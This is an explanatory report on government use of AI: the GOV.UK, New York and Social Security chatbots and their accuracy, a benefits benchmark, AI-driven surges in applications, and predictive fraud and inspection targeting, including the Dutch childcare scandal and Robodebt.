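A general-purpose chatbot answers partly from what its language model absorbed in training, which may be out of date or come from another country's rules. Many government chatbots add a search step, so that the model writes its answer from official text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how it works in a chatbot that answers questions from the guidance on the UK government's website:

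1. **Preparing the pages.** Software filters the website's guidance, favouring current and authoritative pages and dropping any that contain personal information. It then splits the pages into sections and keeps their headings, so that each section makes sense by itself.
2. **Sorting the question.** A language model classes each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer. A filter blocks inappropriate messages.
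3. **Searching.** The system compares the meaning of the question with the meaning of each section. "My boss won't pay me while I'm ill" can therefore find the page on statutory sick pay, although they share few words.
4. **Writing.** The model receives the best matches with an instruction to use nothing else, and links to the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
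5. **Checking.** A second filter examines the answer before the user sees it.

This makes invented rules less likely, but things can still go wrong at every step. The website may have no page on the subject, or the search may pick the wrong section. The model may leave out a condition, and people often don't mention the fact that would change the answer.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes in the UK, found misleading answers when it tested the chatbot in May 2026. It asked whether somebody who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, and the chatbot answered that no tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The search step may have caused the error by retrieving a passage about gifts to a husband or wife, which are usually exempt. A model could follow that passage faithfully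 and still mislead someone asking about a sister.

Another answer in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) was right only for some people. When a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a winter heating payment, the chatbot began by confidently saying they would not have to. The repayment rule applies to total taxable income above £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent would have to repay. The chatbot later suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed this.

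### The GOV.UK pilots

The Government Digital Service tested the chatbot in two public pilots before releasing it. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people used it inside the government's phone app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed this test still got part of the question right.

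The chatbot now answers 88% of questions within the scope of government guidance. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

The accuracy figure is based on a decent sample, as the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot alone. But the service evaluated its own product, using subject experts and automated tools. LITRG's tests suggested lower accuracy on tax, though it acknowledges that it asked far fewer questions. Both could be right, because accuracy on one topic can be well below the average across all topics. Tax is among the subjects that people ask about most.

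The evidence on satisfaction is much weaker. In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people answered, so the true satisfaction rate among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. An earlier pilot with about 1,000 users had almost the same results, with nearly 70% finding the chatbot useful and just under 65% satisfied (UKAuthority, *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*). Users may not notice better accuracy, since most can't check it, or the second survey may have been too small to detect a change.

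Among other changes between the first pilot and the wider release, the team made the chatbot ask a clarifying question first, because some people on the website had phrased their questions too vaguely to get an answer. The safety filters blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate replies. It is still slow, taking 10.7 seconds on average to answer, because the more accurate models are slower. People were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies.

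The Government Digital Service released the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to the service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so fewer than 2% had tried the chatbot.

One aim of the chatbot is to relieve other channels, such as the government's helplines, which take more than 100,000 calls a day. In its first seven weeks it answered about 300 questions a day, too few to make a noticeable difference, though the service had not yet advertised it. Some people in the pilots said it had saved them a phone call. The service could test whether the chatbot reduces calls by inviting a random half of new app users to try it, then asking both halves a month later whether they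 had phoned a department.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. In 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that it was telling users that illegal practices were allowed. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless businesses in 2020. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

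The reporters chose their own questions, so their tests can't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But an owner who followed any one of these answers could have harmed workers or tenants and faced a penalty. The city then improved some answers, added a warning not to treat them as legal advice, and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would take, making errors less likely but the tool less useful.

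The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that in January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested shutting the chatbot down to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

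The chatbot belonged to MyCity, a much larger project to bring the city's online services together. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed MyCity poorly and spent $100 million on it. Poor management probably explains part of the chatbot's failure, so the case is weak evidence against public chatbots in general, but better evidence for testing them before release. The British team set its accuracy criteria and ran pilots before the full release, whereas journalists looking for errors found New York's most serious ones after the public had been using the tool for months.

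### Calls handled and problems solved

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, uses automation on a far larger scale. In April 2025 it put an AI telephone agent on its national helpline. Callers describe their problem, and the agent draws on prepared answers to 74 common questions. Callers can also use automated menus for simple tasks, such as replacing a Medicare card.

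*Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) is an audit of the helpline's figures by the agency's watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General. It accounts for about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025.

| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee called back | 24 million | 25% |
| An employee answered after a wait on hold | 9 million | 10% |
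| The caller gave up, or the callback failed | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

The inspector general found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Automation accounts for the whole increase, with automated calls rising from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. These figures imply that employees served about 33 million callers, down from roughly 37 million, though the inspector general did not check the earlier year's data.

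An automated call counts as handled if the software served the caller and did not pass them to an employee, so a call can count as handled even when the caller's problem was not solved. Suppose the software handles 100 calls. Sixty callers get what they need, 25 hang up unsatisfied and phone again until they reach an employee, and 15 give up. The record shows 100 callers served by automation and another 25 served by staff. Employees did not have to take 75 of the calls, but 15 of those came from people whose problems remain unsolved.

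Nobody knows the real proportions. Only callers who spoke to an employee can take the agency's survey after the call, and 87% of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact. The agency collects feedback on its automated services through its website, where it is mixed with comments on every other channel.

Informal tests suggest that the unsatisfied group is not small. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls by the organisation, which represents older Americans. The agent couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and sometimes confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. A lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the agent disconnected some clients because it treated their questions as answered. Those calls would probably count as handled.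 The lawyer also said the agent had improved dramatically since its launch.

Former officials told KFF Health News that the Social Security Administration had worked on a phone chatbot under the previous administration and judged it not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the chief information officer, wanted to clean up the policy data it relied on first so that its answers would be consistent. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* also reports the agency's claim that the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls by July 2025, about three months after its launch. A bot can reach that share quickly because it answers calls first, so the figure does not measure its ability alone.

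The agency's main measure of waiting time, the average speed of answer, has a similar problem, because anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes. The average fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September. In September, people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour.

Those waits had also fallen. Automation may well have helped, but a surge of calls caused by a new law early in the year also passed during the same months. In July the agency moved about 1,000 field-office workers a day onto the helpline, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The inspector general did not examine how this affected service in the field offices.

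In June 2026 the Social Security Administration told Congress that self-service or callbacks now "resolved" nearly 74% of helpline calls (*SSA Testimony FY 2027 Budget* (2026)). A callback only puts the caller in touch with an employee, so counting it as a resolution leaves out what the employee then did. In the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates' *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a survey of 187 people who represent claimants, nearly half said they rarely or never settled a client's issue with one contact. They complained mostly about employees in distant offices who couldn't act on the case, and they deal with harder problems than most callers do. Still, the survey shows that a call answered by a person can leave the problem unsolved.

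The agency could measure how often the software resolves callers' problems without much new technology. It could offer the survey to people who spoke only to the software, and count how many of them phone again within a week. It already reviews transcripts of automated calls to find faults, so it could also have experienced staff grade a random sample of the transcripts and publish the results.

### How well current models answer benefits questions

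The chatbots in these cases ran on models from different years, some now old. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) gives a more current view by testing general-purpose models on SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. As of 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%, compared with 68.1% for the leader in the first round of results in June.

The benchmark has 459 scenarios, and the company uses 230 of them for published scores. Each starts with a question a client might type, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. A second model plays the client and gives further facts, such as the size of the bonus, if the tested model asks. A third model then marks the conversation against criteria that SNAP experts have approved. The score is the share of criteria met, so a model that scores 77% typically misses one or two of the six or seven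 criteria in a conversation. A missed criterion could concern a minor detail or the fact that decides the case.

The model that marked the answers agreed with human experts on 80.6% of a sample of criteria. It wrongly failed an answer about twice as often as it wrongly passed one, so the published scores are probably a few points too low.

The models in the June study gained more from asking questions than from searching the web. Their average score was 28% when they answered immediately from memory, 33% with web search, 53% with a conversation but no search, and 58% with both. This supports the British team's decision to add clarifying questions and counts against systems that match a caller's first sentence to a stock answer.

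Models did worst when the answer depended on some recent changes in the law or on the procedures of a particular state or local office. Those procedures are often unpublished, and a better model can't find rules that aren't online. Vals AI suggests that states build chatbots on their own internal manuals. Such chatbots might do considerably better, but the benchmark doesn't test them.

They would also have to be much faster. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per question, at a cost of $3.95, while GOV.UK Chat replies in about 11 seconds. A faster model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took a little over three minutes and scored 65%. An agency can't assume that a chatbot fast enough to answer while people wait will match the top score.

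Some US states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. In 2027, Medicaid and SNAP will adopt stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often, so the chatbots will have to handle new rules just as more people need to ask about them.

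### When applicants use AI too

Writing to a public body used to take time and some skill, which limited how many people did it and how much they wrote. A chatbot can now turn a refusal letter into a legal-sounding appeal in a minute. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) study how this affects the services that receive the letters.

They define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, or both, caused by AI agents and large enough to substantially strain the service. They count ordinary consumer chatbots as agents because most can now search the web and use other tools.

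To find cases, they scanned 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model proposed 2,288 services and searched the web for evidence about most of them, and a human reviewer made the final choice. A case had to pass three tests:

- AI could plausibly make requests to this service easier.
- Official statements or other good sources showed that demand had changed.
- An official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change.

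Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed screening. Officials named AI as a cause in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did everything else by hand. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

Schmitz and colleagues state that their method supports no causal claims and can't show how common flooding is. They have yearly request figures for only 25 of the cases, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Officials may recognise a chatbot's style in a letter and conclude that AI produced the surge, although some of the writers would have sent a letter anyway. A government that wants to restrict requests also has a reason to blame AI for them.

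If the study were wrong that AI is changing some requests, officials in many countries and kinds of service would all have to be making the same mistake independently. That is a fair argument for the finding, but it doesn't help much in estimating the size of the effect, which the study could have understated or overstated.

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about pensions and benefits, are one of the more serious examples. Some of them reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and attributed it largely to claims written with AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People who would once have accepted a refusal now challenge it because it has become easy, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chance of winning has improved.

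Whether the extra cases are a problem or a benefit depends on how many deserve to succeed. Suppose a court used to hear 1,000 cases a year, of which claimants won 300, and now hears 550 more. If the new cases are just as strong, claimants win another 165, which would mean the old system was leaving many wrong refusals in place. If only one in ten of the new cases succeeds, 55 more people win and the court has to hear 495 more cases that fail. Courts record outcomes, so researchers could find out which scenario is closer to the truth.

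### How extra requests can cancel a saving

Easier access to public services was increasing demand before chatbots. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, requests rose by 33%, which is enough to cancel out a 25% saving on each request.

A hypothetical grant office receives 12,000 applications a month, each needing an hour of staff time, and 60% of the applicants are eligible. The office adopts AI tools that cut the time to 45 minutes. Applicants then start using AI to write their applications, which brings in additional applicants, half of whom are eligible.

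| Stage | Applications a month | Minutes each | Staff hours | Eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12,000 | 60 | 12,000 | 7,200 |
| The office uses AI | 12,000 | 45 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Applicants use AI too | 16,000 | 45 | 12,000 | 9,200 |
| Applications also get longer | 16,000 | 55 | 14,700 | 9,200 |
| A fee cuts the number back | 12,000 | 55 | 11,000 | 6,900 |

In the third row, each application takes 25% less time, but the office needs as many hours as it did at the start because 2,000 more eligible people apply each month. The time saved per application therefore doesn't reduce the budget, but it lets the office handle the extra applications.

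The more time a tool saves per request, the more requests have to rise to cancel the saving. A rise of about 11% in requests cancels a 10% cut in the time per request, but requests would have to double to cancel a 50% cut.

Besides staff time, governments also have to pay for grants to the new eligible applicants, and may not have budgeted for them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past.

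### Fees and limits, or more capacity

A government facing such a surge can discourage requests or get better at processing them. Fees, limits on requests per person and compulsory appointments are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges. Schmitz and colleagues expect them to prevent most operational breakdowns. In the cases they studied, the strain has been moderate so far.

The drawback of these measures is that a fee puts off poor applicants more than rich ones, and an appointment is harder for someone who is ill or can't take time off work. Even if the fee deters eligible and ineligible people equally, as the last row of the table assumes, the office ends up with fewer eligible applicants than it had before anyone used AI. The loss is greater if the fee mainly deters people on low incomes. In many places, charging for welfare applications is illegal.

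Fees also do little to shorten applications. The office in the table still needs 11,000 hours after it brings the number of applications back to 12,000, because each one takes longer to read.

Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, which let people ask to see official documents, and cited a wave of AI-generated requests. A fee would deter someone sending hundreds of automated requests, but also a person who wants to see one file about their own case, unless the rules exempt them. Other measures can be narrower, such as a Dutch reform that stopped agents who lodged objections to property valuations for owners from collecting fees on certain requests, while the owners could still object.

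Adding capacity avoids these problems but takes longer. A government can hire staff, use AI to process requests, or redesign the service around short structured forms so that staff don't have to read very long letters. Redesign often needs new laws and cooperation between agencies, and can take years. AI processing is quicker to add, but many legal systems restrict automated decisions, and the evidence on how well people catch AI's mistakes is mixed.

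Governments in the study added barriers in 14 of the 84 cases, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well any of these responses worked, so they based their forecast that barriers would be effective on earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns.

They fear that governments will default to fees and limits because nothing else works fast enough once a surge arrives. They recommend identifying the most exposed services now, starting with those that offer money and have relied on complicated procedures to keep demand down. They also want governments to clarify which responses the law allows and to link the most exposed services to a digital identity system. Such a system could limit each person to a fair number of requests and fill in details the government already holds, which would save time for applicants and staff.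 Identity checks can also be a barrier, so people who can't prove who they are online would need another way to apply.

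## Choosing whom to inspect, audit or help

Services with more applications than their staff can examine closely have to choose among them, and tax authorities, safety inspectors and aid programmes face a similar choice. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces but can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Some agencies use a predictive model to choose. Accurate predictions help the same inspectors prevent more injuries or recover more tax, but errors lead them to investigate people who have done nothing wrong. Fraud systems that treated such people as guilty have cost the Dutch and Australian governments billions in redress.

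### From past cases to a ranked list

To rank tax returns, software looks for features, such as unusually large expenses, that are more common in past returns auditors found to be false. It gives each feature a weight and combines the weights into a score for every new return, often between 0 and 1. Auditors then check returns, starting with the highest scores, until they run out of time.

A high score means that a tax return resembles past returns that turned out to be false. It doesn't prove wrongdoing. What the score predicts depends on what the old records measured. If auditors recorded every error, the model predicts errors, whether the taxpayer lied or misread the form.

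### What past records leave out

The main problem in building these models is that past records cover only the cases somebody chose to check. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 benefit claimants, and 5% of claims in both contain an error. Officials check 2,000 claims in the north and 200 in the south, because they have always considered the north a problem area. They find 100 errors in the north and 10 in the south. If the software treats every unchecked claim as correct, it will estimate that errors are ten times as common in the north. It then sends more officials there, they find more errors, and the next year's records are even more lopsided.

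The agency can avoid this by training the model only on the claims that officials checked, since 5% of those were wrong in both districts. But that fails if officials chose which claims to check differently in each district. If they checked southern claims only after a tip-off, perhaps 80 of the 200 would be wrong. The model would then learn that southern claims are eight times as likely to contain an error, although the true error rate is still the same in both districts.

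The remedy is to check some cases at random. This is the only way to learn what the claims that nobody suspects look like. It also lets the agency test its model, which is useless if the cases it picks turn up no more errors than random ones. But most random checks find nothing, so a manager who has to show results may be tempted to cut them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When an offence is rare, even an unbiased model can produce mostly false positives. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000, or 1%, are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it classifies about 95% of claims correctly. But it flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, which means about 86% of the flagged claims are honest.

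The table shows how this changes with the amount of fraud, for the same model and the same 100,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

A better model helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. If 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that wrongly flags only 1% of honest claims still flags 990 of them to catch 800 frauds.

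The list is still useful, because checks on flagged claims would find one fraud in every seven, compared with one in every 100 for random checks. Officials can save a great deal of effort by reviewing flagged claims without presuming guilt, but an agency that treats every flag as proof of fraud would accuse 4,950 innocent people.

Checks also burden innocent people, even when they are cleared. They may have to find old receipts, or wait for money they need until an official reviews their file.

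### Which workplaces to inspect

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated how much OSHA could gain from a better list of workplaces to inspect. Their data were unusually good because the agency had chosen some of its inspections at random. The programme sent inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, which had injury rates two to four times the national average (Arnold Ventures, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*).

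Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This implies that a similar workplace without an inspection had about 27 in that time.

The researchers then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. It could have prevented nearly as many by simply inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries.

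The workplaces with the most expected injuries may not be the ones where an inspection would prevent the most. Suppose a slaughterhouse expects 60 injuries and an inspection would prevent one, while a warehouse expects 30 and an inspection would prevent four. Ranking by danger would send the inspector to the slaughterhouse, where the visit would prevent three fewer injuries. To rank workplaces by injuries prevented, an agency needs to know what its inspections achieve, which takes random assignment or something close to it. The OSHA result is encouraging for agencies without such data, because ranking by danger captured most of the gain.

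The 9% comes from an experiment, but the doubling is a calculation that nobody has tested by sending inspectors to the workplaces on the new list. Employers might also change their behavior, for example by reporting fewer injuries once they learn that high numbers bring an inspector. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, still makes a reasonable case that agencies should use these methods, since their budgets are unlikely to grow.

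Economists have since applied the idea of ranking by effect to tax audits. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, use Pakistan's income tax returns to estimate how much an audit of each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would change the tax the person pays in later years, and what it would cost to carry out. An audit that recovers little now may still be worthwhile if the taxpayer files honestly for the next decade. Months of an inspector's time may outweigh even a large recovery.

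### Tax audits on paper and in the field

Models can look very good in tests on old tax records. In Italy, economists calculated that detected evasion among sole traders would have risen by as much as 39% if the least promising 10% of audits had been replaced with ones chosen by an algorithm. Their method accounts for inspectors having chosen the audits in the records, but it assumes that inspectors would carry out the algorithm's audits as thoroughly as their own.

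*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes a field trial in Senegal in which the tax authority let inspectors choose half of its annual audits and used a transparent scoring formula to choose the other half. The World Bank's version of the paper reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the formula, and that those audits detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

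In a version from CEPR, a European network of economists, the shortfall in detected evasion is 89%. The inspectors chose better in both versions, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers estimate it.

The formula was simple. Machine learning might have done better, but Bachas and colleagues calculated that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They think the data were poor and lacked some of what inspectors knew about local firms. A tax authority that receives records from banks and employers has much more data, so the result may not apply in richer countries.

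Senegal's experiment tested the algorithm's choices and the inspectors' choices separately, so it can't show what inspectors would have found if they had seen the algorithm's scores before choosing. In the US child-protection trial, social workers saw a risk score and combined it with what they already knew, and children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

### Finding the poorest by their phone records

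When governments use a model to choose who gets aid, missing a poor household is a more serious mistake than giving money to one that is slightly less poor, because the missed household may go hungry.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash by mobile phone to 60,000 of the country's poorest people but lacked a good register of household incomes. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) explains that the government used satellite images to find the poorest districts. A model then estimated each phone subscriber's wealth from their phone use, and the government paid the poorest subscribers in those districts.

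In Togo, using phone records to choose whom to help reached poor people more accurately than choosing by area or occupation. The evaluators estimated that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the area-based options the government had considered. It would have excluded more than choosing from a complete register of households, but Togo didn't have one and could not have built it in time.

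The model was trained on surveys in which interviewers asked a sample of people about their living conditions, so its training data didn't depend on whom officials had helped before. But it couldn't score people without a phone, because they had no phone records.

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether machine learning applied to phone data could identify "ultra-poor" households in Afghanistan that qualified for an anti-poverty programme. The study measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that did not qualify. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Phone data scored 0.68, compared with 0.71 for a survey of what households consume and 0.73 for a survey of what they own, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the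 field.

Phone data were nearly as accurate as surveys, but no method was very accurate. Each would rank more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Combining phone and survey data worked better than using either alone.

Both evaluations compared lists of recipients with survey measures of poverty. This is a sound way to test the lists, but neither evaluation measured whether better targeting left people better off. The Afghan study was also a retrospective test on a programme that had chosen its recipients in another way, whereas Togo used its model to distribute payments.

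### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021, while the Netherlands was still dealing with a scandal over childcare benefits, the city of Amsterdam began trying to build a welfare-fraud model that would treat people fairly. The model, Smart Check, flagged new social assistance applications for further investigation.

The City of Amsterdam took more care than most with Smart Check, a model that marked applications for investigation. In a public register of algorithms, the city disclosed that the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. An employee checked each application the model marked. The city ran a pilot from April to July 2023 before deciding whether to keep the model.

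Engineers tested the model for bias before the pilot. The early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the engineers changed how much weight the training gave to different groups' cases. The bias in the test data shrank, but the revised model was biased again when it processed live applications, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists, to whom the city had disclosed several versions of the algorithm, reported that the pilot showed the system was still neither fair nor effective, and the city scrapped it.

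The correction probably failed partly because the training records came from people whom officials had chosen to investigate, while the live system was used on everyone who applied. A correction that balances errors in the first group does not necessarily balance them in the second.

Arithmetic also limits how fair such a model can be. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 applications in group A and 50 in group B contain a serious error. The model treats the groups alike in two ways. It catches 60% of the errors in each group, and 30% of its flags in each group are correct.

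| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a serious error | 100 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 30 |
| Total flags | 200 | 100 |
| Correct applications wrongly flagged | 140 of 900 | 70 of 950 |
| Chance that a correct application is flagged | 16% | 7% |

An honest applicant in group A is twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. Engineers can equalise that chance, but then a flag is less likely to be correct in one group than in the other, or the model catches a smaller share of one group's errors. When groups make errors at different rates, no imperfect model can equalise all three measures. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, which is more a political choice than a technical one.

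Amsterdam's four-month pilot served its purpose, although critics can reasonably say that the city spent years and a lot of money on a tool it then abandoned. The national benefits agency had used its own model for more than six years before anyone properly examined whom it selected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim back part of what they pay for childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated it. Parents receive the money in advance and may have to repay it if their claim later proves wrong.

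From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran a machine-learning model each month on new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefits. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, explains how it worked. The average score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The agency withheld payment of the new claim or the increase until the check was finished, which took from one month to several for new claimants.

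The agency first trained the model mostly on claims that staff had already checked by hand, and later also on claims the model had selected. It added some randomly chosen claims, which should have limited the bias but evidently did not remove it. One of the model's indicators was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and the data protection authority ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

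Nationality's weight in the model fell as the model processed more correct claims from non-Dutch people, and the agency had removed the indicator by 2019. But Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledged that another indicator, based on a person's citizen service number and meant to show how long they had been in the country, was also linked to nationality.

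Staff checked about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. Low earners receive the largest benefits, which explains part of this, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

Staff, not the model, decided whether people were entitled to the benefit, and they didn't know a claim's score or why the software had picked it. Most of the damage came from the rules they applied. The agency could stop the benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the childcare bill. Human review gave little protection because the reviewers were applying a harsh rule correctly.

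In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives criticised these rules for their "all or nothing" approach to repayment and their lack of a hardship clause for exceptional cases. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents under an "80/20" approach, knowing that some would be law-abiding and have no means of redress. Parents whom the agency accused of malice or gross negligence could not repay in instalments. The administrative courts upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

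The committee's remit left out the risk profiles, so its report doesn't show how much of the harm began with the model. The model was built to predict errors, which the wider system then punished as fraud. A later inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the law had erased the difference between fraud and honest mistakes. It also found that ministries had justified cuts partly by expecting to recover wrongly paid benefits, which gave officials a reason to look for fraud where there was none.

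The agency also added the scores to fraud investigations and to work on terrorist financing, although the ministry had earlier told parliament that its fraud team did not use the model. A high score meant to flag a form for checking could therefore become part of a much more serious inquiry into a person.

About 70,000 people have come forward as possible victims and the government has recognised 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In October 2026 the redress budget was approaching €12 billion. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, though the money also covers running the scheme and wider support. By comparison, the data protection authority's fine for unlawful use of nationality data was €2.75 million in total (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

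The Dutch government wants to finish compensating victims of the childcare benefits scandal by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most damage claims settles about 300 a month and needs to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Over 15 months, it would settle 4,500 claims at the current pace and about 10,000 at the required pace.

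The cost to the state may rise further, because a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent in a ruling published on 25 November 2026. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, involved no machine learning. It applied a fixed rule to data from the tax office.

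Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks, while the tax office has a record of their income for the whole year. When the two records did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the scheme divided the yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits, with no earnings, from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The student therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits and receives a demand to repay benefits.

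The software worked as designed, but its averaging rule was wrong for anyone with uneven earnings, which many people on benefits have. Officials had previously looked into mismatches themselves, often by asking employers, but Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes years later. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some went without food and some died by suicide. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people.

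In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. The government expects to make the payments before the end of the year and plans to exempt them from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the two settlements and the unlawful debts, which the government had to refund or cancel. Forecasts of savings from fraud detection, such as the UK's £6 billion a year from reducing fraud and error, rarely allow for such costs.

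### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's case is smaller, but it shows most clearly what happens when nobody reviews a flag. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that used programmed rules to compare claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer opened. If the claimant didn't reply in time or gave an answer the rules treated as suspicious, the system issued a finding of fraud.

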